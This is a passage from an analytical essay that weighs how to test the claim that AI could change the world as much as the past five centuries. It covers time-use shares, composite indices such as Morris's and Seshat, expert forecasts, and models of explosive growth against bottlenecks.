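The view that little has changed is also a weak objection to the five-century claim. If five centuries hardly altered everyday experience, AI could match their effect while hardly altering it either. The view is a better argument against using everyday life as a test at all, and a forecaster who finds it convincing could choose another dimension before publishing the claim. It also gives a reason to expect less from AI than its promoters do, since a technology could replace nearly everyone's job and still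 leave most of what people care about in place.

### What AI would have to change

For the office worker's day to change as much again as it has in the past, about half of the waking day, or roughly seven and a half hours, would have to become wholly different. Paid work takes up only 326 minutes, or 36%, of the average waking day, because the average includes weekends and holidays, so even automating all of it would not be enough.

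What people do with the freed time matters as much. Suppose AI takes over the office worker's job, and the worker spends those hours seeing friends, cooking and gardening. Then 36% of the 2025 day has gone, but no activity in the later day is new, because people already did all these things in 2025. The average of the two shares is 18%, compared with 50% for the change since 1500. The worker's life would change enormously, but retired people already live this way.

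If the worker instead filled the time with something that does not exist yet, both shares would be 36%. If AI also replaced television with an entirely new kind of entertainment, both would rise to 50%, roughly matching the past. A forecaster should say in advance which share to use, or use the average of both, because the answer can depend entirely on that choice.

The rule about an hour's instruction may understate how much AI changes a day, because people can quickly learn to use a system that understands ordinary speech. Under that rule alone, a manager who used to direct ten employees and now directs ten AI agents might count as doing the same job. Raters could avoid this by also counting an activity as wholly different if AI now does most of what people used to do in it.

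AI could also change some of the parts of the day that were most stable from 1500 to 2025, and socialising is the clearest example. The telephone changed how people talk at a distance, but they were still talking to a person. If people spent most of their social time with AI companions, raters would have to count that time as wholly different. But socialising takes up only 31 of the 50 minutes in the table's row for company and sport, so this would add at most 3% of the waking day, which seems too little for such a change. A forecaster who thinks human company matters more than television could give social time extra weight, provided they fix the weights beforehand.

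Television is the best precedent for a fast change in everyday life. The share of American homes with a television rose from about a tenth in 1950 to nearly nine tenths in 1960, and watching television now takes up 15% of the office worker's waking time. The test requires a change more than three times as large in half the time. Giving people televisions was also much easier than replacing their jobs would be, because nobody had to reorganise a company or change a law first.

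The surveys published in 2026 show nothing close to this. The Washington Times (2026) reports a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025 in which one in four American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) on the job. Workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use it as those with only a high school diploma. If the quarter who used it did an eighth of their work with it, which is a guess, AI would account for about 10 of the average worker's 911 waking minutes, or 1%. AI use outside work would have to be very large to bring the total near half.

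Leisure has changed slowly as well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Americans spent 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015. Face-to-face socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35. That decade included the pandemic and the spread of short videos, so AI can explain at most part of these changes. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in autumn 2025, which left a gap in that year's figures.

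Both surveys describe 2025, and neither is well suited to detecting a large change at work. The time-use survey records what people were doing, not how they did it. Someone who wrote a report by hand, someone who typed it and someone who asked an AI to write it would all appear as "working". The 8.5-hour working day is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed little, since the working day also stayed fairly long while almost everything people did in it changed. Time-use surveys could fill this gap by adding a question about whether a person or an AI did most of each activity.

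## Combining the dimensions into one verdict

The five tests give results in different units: doublings for output and energy, years for lifespan, and percentages for institutions and everyday life. AI could easily pass some tests and fail others, so a forecaster needs a rule for turning five results into one answer.

The usual tool is a composite index, which scales, weights and adds several indicators into a single number. But when the dimensions give different answers, the combined answer can depend on the index's design. Counting how many dimensions pass is cruder, but it leaves less room to choose the answer.

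### Three steps that can each reverse the answer

Most composite indices have the form

I = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here *sᵢ* is the scaled score on dimension *i*, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. A simple way to scale the five dimensions is to divide the new change by the change since 1500, so that a score of 1 means "as large as the last five centuries". The table does this for an invented five-year run, using the thresholds from the earlier sections. (The historical figures for institutions and everyday life are invented too.)

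| Dimension | Change since 1500 | Change in the run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 4.2 doublings | 6 doublings | 1.43 |
| Energy capture | 2.6 doublings | 4 doublings | 1.54 |
| Lifespan | 43 years | 20 years | 0.47 |
| Institutions | 43% replaced | 26% replaced | 0.60 |
| Everyday life | 37% changed | 40% changed | 1.08 |

With equal weights the index is 1.02, so this run changed the world slightly more than the previous five centuries did. But output and energy tend to rise together, so giving each a full weight arguably counts material growth twice. If the two share one weight, the index falls to 0.91, which means the run changed the world less than those centuries did. Both weightings are defensible, and the data provide no reason to prefer either.

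The other two steps can also reverse the answer. If we scale lifespan by doublings instead of years, its score drops to 0.27 and the equally weighted index to 0.99. If we keep the original scores but multiply them and take the fifth root (the geometric mean), the index is 0.92, because this method penalises uneven scores.

This run's result is close to 1, so small choices can change the verdict. Different weights could produce any figure from 0.47 to 1.54. All possible weights would give the same verdict only if every score were above 1 or every score were below 1, and an index would then be unnecessary.

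### Six lines that bend together

Muehlhauser did not need to weight his measures because they agreed. In 2017 he charted life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people above extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies, from 1000 BC to AD 2000. All six lines are almost flat for 2,800 years and rise sharply soon after 1800. World life expectancy, for example, may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

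By his estimate, the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's people, more than any other catastrophe on his list, yet it caused no lasting change in any of the lines. Mortimer can still be right that those years were formative, because a chart of long-run averages shows only lasting changes.

The chart's linear axes hide most of the change before 1800. Muehlhauser's GDP figures, which come from DeLong, stay between about $90 and $200 per person until then and reach $6,539 in 2000. A rise from $90 to $200 more than doubles people's income, but it takes up less than 2% of the chart's height. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling covers the same distance, it would take up nearly a fifth. The curve would still bend upward, since income doubled about five times in the two centuries after 1800, but the earlier changes would be visible too.

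Each line also has its own vertical axis, so the chart can't show whether lifespan changed more than energy capture. It shows that the changes happened at similar times, which is enough for Muehlhauser's purpose, but supporting the five-century claim also requires comparing their sizes.

He also had to leave out how happy people feel and how good their relationships are, both of which he considers fundamental, because nobody has measured either for long enough. If they have barely changed since 1500, the six steep lines exaggerate how much life has improved.

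### Morris's index, and how a single score could carry it

Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, combines scores for energy capture, organisation, war-making and information technology in the most developed parts of East and West. The region that did best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for that year, and all other scores for the trait are proportional. He measures organisation by the population of each region's largest city. Tokyo's 26.7 million people gave the East 250 points in 2000, so each point represents 106,800 residents.

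Morris weights the four traits equally because he has no particular reason to do otherwise. In a 2013 talk, he conceded that this "may be wrong" but said he saw no other way to do it.

| Western score | 1500 | 1900 | 2000 | Rise since 1500 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 29.42 | 100.25 | 250.00 | 8.5-fold | 3.1 |
| Organisation | 3.75 | 61.80 | 156.37 | 42-fold | 5.4 |
| War-making | 0.13 | 5.00 | 250.00 | 1,900-fold | 10.9 |
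| Information technology | 0.05 | 3.19 | 250.00 | 5,000-fold | 12.3 |
| Total | 33.35 | 170.24 | 906.37 | 27-fold | 4.8 |

The East went from 39.20 points to 564.83, a 14-fold rise.

The dimensions have equal weights only in 2000. In 1500, energy capture supplied 88% of the Western total, while war-making and information technology together supplied 0.5%. Between 1500 and 1700, as printed books spread, the information technology score nearly tripled but added only 0.09 points, while energy capture rose by less than a fifth and added 5.45 points. From 1500 to 2000, however, war-making and information technology account for 57% of the points gained.

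This pattern comes from the choice of 2000 as the reference year. If Morris had given 250 points to the best score in 1900, the same evidence would put the Western total at 99 in 1500 and about 33,000 in 2000. The rise would be 337-fold, or 8.4 doublings instead of 4.8.

The information score also relies heavily on judgement. Morris scores literacy and numeracy, then applies a multiplier for how advanced information technology was. For Japan, this gives 30 × 0.01 in 1900 and 100 × 1.89 in 2000, a 630-fold rise. The literacy and numeracy score rose by a factor of about three, and the multiplier rose by a factor of 189.

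Such choices can change the result of even a simple comparison. The Western total rose far more in the twentieth century (736 points) than from 1500 to 1900 (137 points). But the average number of doublings across the four traits was higher in the earlier period, at 4.3 compared with 3.6. Someone who thinks the size of one city is a poor guide to organisation could drop that trait, and then the twentieth century has the slightly higher average, at 4.4 compared with 4.3.

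Over the last five centuries, the Western total rose 27-fold. A 96-fold rise in the information score would multiply it by 27 again, with every other score unchanged. The Bank of Canada paper discussed above estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew about 26-fold a year. If Morris's information score grew that fast, it would rise 96-fold in under a year and a half, and the total would rise 27-fold even if nobody lived longer, travelled faster or worked differently.

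Morris designed the index to compare East with West at the same date, not to measure how much either had changed. He calls it "chainsaw art" and asks only whether its errors are large enough to distort the overall shape of history. By his tests, errors of 10% would not change the pattern, but errors of 20% would. He also considered using energy alone, which gives a similar curve until 1900, but rejected it because energy capture little more than doubled in the twentieth century, while war-making capacity rose fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold.

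### Letting the data choose the weights

Statisticians can also derive weights from the data. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, using Seshat, the historical databank described earlier. They coded whatever society occupied each of three places in ten world regions, century by century, from the start of farming to 1900 at the latest. They merged 51 variables into nine characteristics. Four describe scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels of authority. The other five are government, infrastructure, writing, types of literature and money.

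Their method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the nine characteristics that varies most between societies. This sum captured 77% of the total variation because the characteristics mostly rise and fall together. If they were unrelated, it would have captured little more than a ninth. All nine contributed about equally to the sum.

Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds everywhere. They left out one region at a time, estimated how the characteristics relate in the others, and used that to predict those characteristics in the region they had left out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score ranged from 0.08 for Southeast Asia to 0.91 for North America. The predictions tended to be worst for regions with few societies to predict.

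Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, accept the 77% figure but not the conclusion that one number is enough. They illustrate the problem with points along a wave, where a straight line through the middle accounts for 98% of the variation but misses the wave. The second component in the Seshat data accounts for only 6% of the variation, but when they plotted it against the first, they found a similar curve. Societies tended to grow in size first, then improve their writing, records and money, and then grow again. Two societies with the same overall score could therefore be quite different.

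Other researchers see societies as falling into groups instead of along a scale. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found two broad types among 271 past societies from an improved version of the data, with five smaller clusters inside them. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters, but attribute them largely to how developed each region already was when its records begin. New evidence may be slow to settle this because many of the studies share a data source. Of eight quantitative studies of social complexity covered by a 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six use Seshat, so those six don't check one another independently.

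We can't use either side's result to weight the dimensions of change over the past five centuries. Both sides used data that stop around the time each region industrialised, which leaves out most of the change since 1500. Seshat's variables are also yes-or-no, so a state that already had courts, judges and paid soldiers in 1500 can't score higher on those variables today.

More fundamentally, the method gives weight to variables that moved together in the past, and AI might break those correlations. Shin and colleagues found no small societies with sophisticated ways of handling information. A company with ten staff and a million AI agents would be something like that.

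### Human development since the 1870s

The best-known composite index, the UN's Human Development Index, measures welfare as the geometric mean of separate scores for income, education and life expectancy. McCants (2025) notes in *The pursuit of well-being* that Prados de la Escosura's historical version covers 115 countries in the late nineteenth century and 162 in more recent years. He also corrected for ceilings on the measures and added political and civil rights.

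Many economists consider such indices arbitrary and prefer GDP. McCants replies that GDP often measures the wrong thing precisely, and quotes Amartya Sen's question about why we must "reject being vaguely right in favor of being precisely wrong". She also describes a broader OECD project, *How Was Life?*, which goes back to 1820 where possible and includes height, personal security, the environment and gender inequality. Its data are weakest for the nineteenth century and for poor regions.

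McCants makes a good case for looking beyond income, but that doesn't require merging everything into one figure. A merged figure can depend heavily on the formula used. Suppose AI leaves the world's scores for income, education and health at 0.8, while a global dictatorship cuts the score for freedom from 0.8 to 0.05. The simple average falls from 0.8 to 0.61, but the geometric mean falls to 0.4. Whether that world has lost a quarter of its development or half is a moral question, and choosing a formula settles it without any moral argument.

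These indices also start too late to cover all five centuries, but they cover the period when most of the growth in output and lifespan happened, so they are useful for checking claims about "a century of progress".

### Asking experts for one number

Experts can weigh the dimensions in their heads. Nate Silver, an American forecaster and writer, devised the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Level 7, for technologies of the decade, includes credit cards. Level 8, for technologies of the century, includes electricity and the car. SuperDataScience, a podcast, gives the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples of Level 9, for technologies of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes like the rise of humans. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that AI could reach Level 10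 within 50 years, once it can do practically anything people can and robots can do nearly as much.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel where AI would stand on this scale by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, gave almost the same answers. Members of the public expected lower levels.

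It isn't clear which level corresponds to the five-century claim. The Industrial Revolution alone is at Level 9, the period since 1500 also includes electricity, the car and much else, and the scale has no rule for combining them. The experts in effect gave the claim an 11% chance by 2040 if it requires Level 10, or 35% if Level 9 is enough.

The answers are also unstable. Among people who took part in both rounds, 26% moved by more than one level in nine months, which is more than the distance between electricity and the Industrial Revolution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all its questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A different panel could therefore give a noticeably different average.

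Two forecasts in the 2026 survey are hard to reconcile. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. Yet the experts' average forecast was a 35% chance that AI's impact would at least match the Industrial Revolution's by 2040. Perhaps experts think AI could have that effect before it matches people at all desk work, or perhaps a few very high answers pulled up the average.

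There is also some evidence that the panel underestimates the pace. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. When the survey opened, the actual figure was 1.5 hours. Before it closed three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Expert ratings are still useful because they can capture changes that no statistic records. They work better for narrow questions with a written rule for answering them, such as whether a particular institution has been replaced, than for estimating the total amount of change.

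### Counting passes

The remaining options don't require anyone to compare years of life with doublings of income. A forecaster could publish five separate results without combining them. This loses no information, but it doesn't settle whether the claim was true, and supporters and critics will each point to the dimensions that suit them.

Requiring a pass on all five dimensions gives a clear verdict that doesn't depend on how they are weighted. But a single failure would then fail the whole test, and lifespan would probably fail, since adding 43 years to it in five years would mean reversing most ageing. Requiring only three passes is too lenient, because output and energy could supply two of them by measuring much the same growth.

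The rule also changes the odds. Suppose each dimension has a 70% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance is then 17% that all five pass, 84% that at least three pass, and 46% that at least four pass, including output. If the dimensions always passed or failed together, the chance would be 70% under every rule. A probability for the five-century claim therefore means little unless the forecaster also states the rule.

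The rule proposed at the start is the best compromise. It requires output to pass, along with at least three of the other four dimensions: energy, lifespan, institutions and everyday life. Growth in material production can't satisfy the claim alone, because even if output and energy both pass, at least two other dimensions must pass too. Failure on any single dimension other than output doesn't defeat the claim. The forecaster should publish the five scores beside the verdict, so that readers can see how narrowly each dimension passed or failed and apply their own weights.

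The drawback of this rule is that a near miss counts the same as no change, and a huge success on one dimension can't make up for a failure on another. In the invented run above, output per person rose 64-fold, energy capture rose 16-fold and people gained 20 years of life. Nobody living through those years would have thought the change small, but the claim would be false because only three dimensions passed.

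The tests for output, energy and lifespan also count only rises. If AI caused a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity and wrecked the economy, the world would have changed enormously, but the claim would still be false. Muehlhauser guesses that we should start to worry about undoing the gains since the Industrial Revolution if the world loses roughly 15% of its people within three decades. A forecaster who fears such a catastrophe should publish a separate claim about it, with its own threshold and probability.

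## Turning the historical gap into a growth rate AI would have to produce

The five-century claim fails if output fails its test, so a forecaster needs to know how fast output would have to grow. If a quantity has to rise *R*-fold in *n* years, its yearly growth rate is

g = R^(1/n) − 1

DeLong's technology index, which combines average income with population, has risen 59-fold since 1500. Repeating that rise in five years would require growth of about 126% a year, more than doubling the index every year. Repeating it in 25 years would require growth of 18% a year. At 2.1% a year, DeLong's figure for the pace since 1870, the same rise would take 196 years.

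| Rise to repeat | Doublings | Growth needed over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Years at 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold (income per person in DeLong's data) | 3.8 | 70% | 30% | 11% | 127 |
| 18-fold (threshold of the output test) | 4.2 | 78% | 34% | 12% | 139 |
| 59-fold (technology index since 1500) | 5.9 | 126% | 50% | 18% | 196 |
| 243-fold (total output) | 7.9 | 200% | 73% | 25% | 264 |
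| 437-fold (technology index since 8000 BC) | 8.8 | 237% | 84% | 28% | 293 |

The required growth rate depends more on the deadline than on the measure of change. Over five years, using the 243-fold rise instead of the 14-fold one roughly triples the rate. Allowing 25 years instead of five cuts the rate to about a seventh.

No large economy has come near the five-year figures. China, the usual example of very fast growth, averaged about 10% a year for three decades. Economists who write about AI often call growth "explosive" once it reaches 30% a year, but at that rate output rises only 3.7-fold in five years, which is about 1.9 of the 4.2 doublings the test requires. Completing all 4.2 would take 11 years.

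### Ten thousand years of progress by 2050

Cotra's forecast, that the world of 2050 may differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of hunter-gatherers, sounds far more extreme than the five-century claim. Counted in doublings, it is only half as large again. DeLong puts the index at 0.062 in 8000 BC and 27.1 today, which is 8.8 doublings, compared with 5.9 since 1500. The 9,500 years before 1500 contributed only 2.9. (If early doublings changed societies more than later ones, as DeLong suspects, the true difference is larger.)

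Cotra's forecast allows 25 years, so it needs growth of 28% a year, less than a quarter of the rate Rosenfeld's five years would require on the same index. That assumes growth jumps to 28% immediately, but Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote job in the early 2030s. If growth stayed at 2% until the end of 2035, it would have to average 48% for the remaining 15 years, or 78% for ten years if it stayed at 2% until the end of 2040.

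### A loop between people and ideas

The case for such rates starts from the fact that growth has sped up before. DeLong estimates that technology grew 0.005% a year in the first five thousand years of farming, 0.17% a year between 1500 and 1770, and at least 2.1% a year after 1870. A common explanation takes Malthus's mechanism, in which better technology supports more people, and adds that more people have more ideas. A population twice as large then finds ideas about twice as fast, so growth speeds up as the population rises.

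In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts:

N ∝ 1 / (t* − t)

Here *N* is the population in year *t*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite at the date *t\**, which they put at Friday, 13 November 2026. Scaled to the 3 billion people alive in 1960, the curve gives 7.5 billion in 2000 and more than 100 billion at the start of 2025. The real figures were about 6 billion and 8 billion. The curve overshot because people had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to a proportional increase in population.

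AI could restore the loop in which higher output produces more researchers, who then raise output further. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can add researchers by building more computers instead of waiting for children to be born and grow up.

### When growth explodes

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the growth of ideas with a standard equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

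Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology and *Ȧ* its yearly change, so the left side is technology's growth rate. *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

The values for the whole economy, *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4, come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%, because some duplicate one another's work. After technology doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes about nine times as many researchers. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at *λ* × 4% / *β*, or 1.25% a year.

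Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that better technology allows proportionally more of it, so that *S* = *kA*. The equation becomes

Ȧ/A = α × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as technology improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if *λ* is smaller. In an invented example, *λ* − *β* is 0.5 and technology starts out growing by 50% a year, compounded continuously. The first doubling then takes 14 months, each later one takes 29% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite technology after four years.

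A prediction of infinite technology is a sign that the formula has stopped applying, since real growth would first meet some limit, such as energy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the equation *Ȧ* = *A* log *A* to show that growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date. The output test requires neither kind of acceleration, since steady growth of 78% a year for five years would pass it.

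With Bloom's figures, *λ* is far below *β*, so automating research across the economy would not by itself cause an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI software may be an exception, because estimates suggest that doubling research effort there more than doubles performance. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that AI improving its own software would be enough to sustain acceleration. The chance is about 65% for AI improving chip designs and technology, and about 80% for AI producing more chips.

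The other way is to automate production. In Trammell's case for explosive growth, machines build more machines without any new workers, and the research budget grows with them. Each new idea then makes both the machines and the budget grow faster, so growth can accelerate even if ideas quickly get harder to find. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, whereas automating research alone might not. Capable robots may therefore matter more to the five-century claim than AI scientists.

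### Forecasts built on the loop

In 2020, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a more sophisticated version of the 1960 curve to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. His median date for infinite output was 2047. A year later, his colleague Tom Davidson added the loop in which ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson saw a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

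In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea of explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates a loop in which investors buy computing power that lets AI take over more tasks, and the resulting rise in output pays for more investment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a much bolder suggestion by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

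The newest model links several fields of research, so that progress in one raises productivity in the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* to run what they call a simple simulation. In that simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years if recent trends in AI continue.

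MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" comes from the equation above. For technology to advance ten times as fast with *λ* = 0.75, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. After ten years it is about 620 times its original size. If research effort increases gradually instead, the answer is similar: it doubles roughly every year.

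They expect far more than that. Computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of AI systems about tenfold, so AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers.

A century of growth at 1.25% a year raises technology only 3.5-fold, or 1.8 doublings, so "a century in a decade" falls far short of the change since 1500. The conservative scenario raises technology about 50-fold in ten years, which nearly matches the 59-fold rise in DeLong's index, although the two measures of technology are not quite the same. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about how fast AI research effort will grow, fairly ordinary assumptions about ideas imply five centuries of technological progress in about a decade.

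### Two per cent through electricity and computers

Sceptics start instead from the fact that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that period, but none seems to have changed the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as observing that an ordinary desk computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore went through nearly 27 doublings while American income per person went through about one and a half.

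Computers and other great inventions may not have raised growth above 2% because new ideas were getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the world's research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Without those inventions, growth might have fallen below 2%. On this view, AI may be the next invention that keeps growth near 2%.

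Cotra replies that 2% growth is not a law of nature, since growth was far slower for most of history. She thinks the two camps rely on different simple precedents, and each has a theory of why the other is wrong. Sceptics have heard people predict a boom from every new technology, so a detailed story about robots building robots does not impress them. People who expect fast growth have heard vague appeals to bottlenecks many times. When they examine specific bottlenecks, they find reasons why growth might not reach 1,000% a year, but no reason why it should stop at 2% or even 10%.

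Electricity and computers took over some tasks and left people to do the rest. The steady 2% growth is good evidence about AI that also takes over only some tasks, but much weaker evidence about the case in dispute, where AI and robots leave people nothing essential to do.

### Weak links

The most developed argument for slow growth is that bottlenecks, meaning slow or scarce steps, limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. Charles Jones calls them weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). For example, computers can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

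Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into an equation for output *Y*, which depends on the amount *Yᵢ* of each task that people or machines complete:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

Here *αᵢ* is the importance of each task, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, the exponent is negative. If machines do unlimited amounts of one task, its term shrinks to zero, but the other terms still hold output down. If the tasks that become free and unlimited made up a share *s* of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

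(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With *σ* at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer, and with Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, it would make the country less than 1% richer. They estimate that cognitive work is about a third of the economy. If AI did all of it for free, output would rise by 19% with *σ* at 0.3.

These calculations assume that the workers and equipment on every other task stay the same. But many of the accountants and programmers AI replaced would look for other work. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and performed as well as those already there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − *σ*) and the gains would be much larger. The table compares the two assumptions and also inverts the formula to show how much of the economy must become free for output to rise 18-fold.

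| *σ* | Gain from free cognitive work, nobody moves | Same, displaced workers move | Share that must be free for an 18-fold rise, nobody moves | Same, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% | 94% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% | 62% | 51% |

No row shows an 18-fold rise from free cognitive work alone. On these assumptions, AI would also have to take over most physical work to pass the output test, which supports Trammell and Korinek's emphasis on production.

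Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time in a model where automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, and new ideas speed up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

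That exception makes an enormous difference to long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that might not be automated for decades, such as calming a dementia patient who is confused at night or rewiring a renovated building. If a few per cent of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Yet in the slower simulation, economies with and without such tasks look the same for 75 years.

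Even in the fast simulation, growth is below 10% in 2040. The simulation would pass the output test by the end of 2050 only if growth averaged 78% a year over some five-year period soon after 2040.

The historical inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". With their main figures, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

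Critics mostly object to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it cites from another version of the simulations. The difference comes largely from assuming earlier automation than Jones will consider. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

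Second Thoughts accepts that regulation and other bottlenecks will slow AI "for a while", but imagines a scenario that avoids them. In 2055, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres and build enough equipment each year to double their number. Ceres has no planning offices or displaced workers to delay them. After ten years the doubling time falls to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario assumes that robots can do every task needed to build more robots, which is the point in dispute.

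The two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. The two sides disagree about whether and when machines will reach that point, and because of weak links, the answer depends heavily on the last few per cent of tasks.

### Experiments that take time

Research also has weak links. In Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. As an example of a bottleneck, if a fifth of a project's time today goes to work that nobody can shorten, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI completes everything else instantly.

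To fit 196 years of progress into five, technology would have to advance 39 times as fast as it has since 1870. If every project had to speed up that much, steps that cannot be shortened could make up no more than 2.6% of a project's current length. If the progress were spread over 25 years instead, they could make up as much as 13%. For rentosertib, the drug discussed earlier, the year of treatment in the final trial is about 9% of the nearly 11 years between choosing its target and the hoped-for approval. That step alone would limit the speed-up to about 11 times.

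This limits how soon each result arrives, but running more projects at once can still produce more results. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best possible experiments. To allow for delays, they assume that fitting a century of progress into a decade takes a 10,000-fold increase in research effort instead of about 1,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort increases ten million-fold.

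But many results depend on earlier ones, which limits how much research can happen at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In standard models, which leave out this limit, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

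Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology, growth explodes later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may only lift growth to a higher steady rate, which could still satisfy the five-century claim if it were high enough. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but says hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises.

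### Low estimates for the next ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate, the share of costs that goes to labour, and the average saving on each task. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti.

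*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time these workers needed for a task by a further 8%. This implies a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year, which is roughly twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

On a log scale, a 20% gain is only about a quarter of a doubling. But the method holds the list of tasks fixed and leaves out any effect of AI on research, so no input could make it predict explosive growth. It can help estimate what AI will do as a tool for today's workers, but it can't test the claim that AI will replace them.

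### What the historical record can settle

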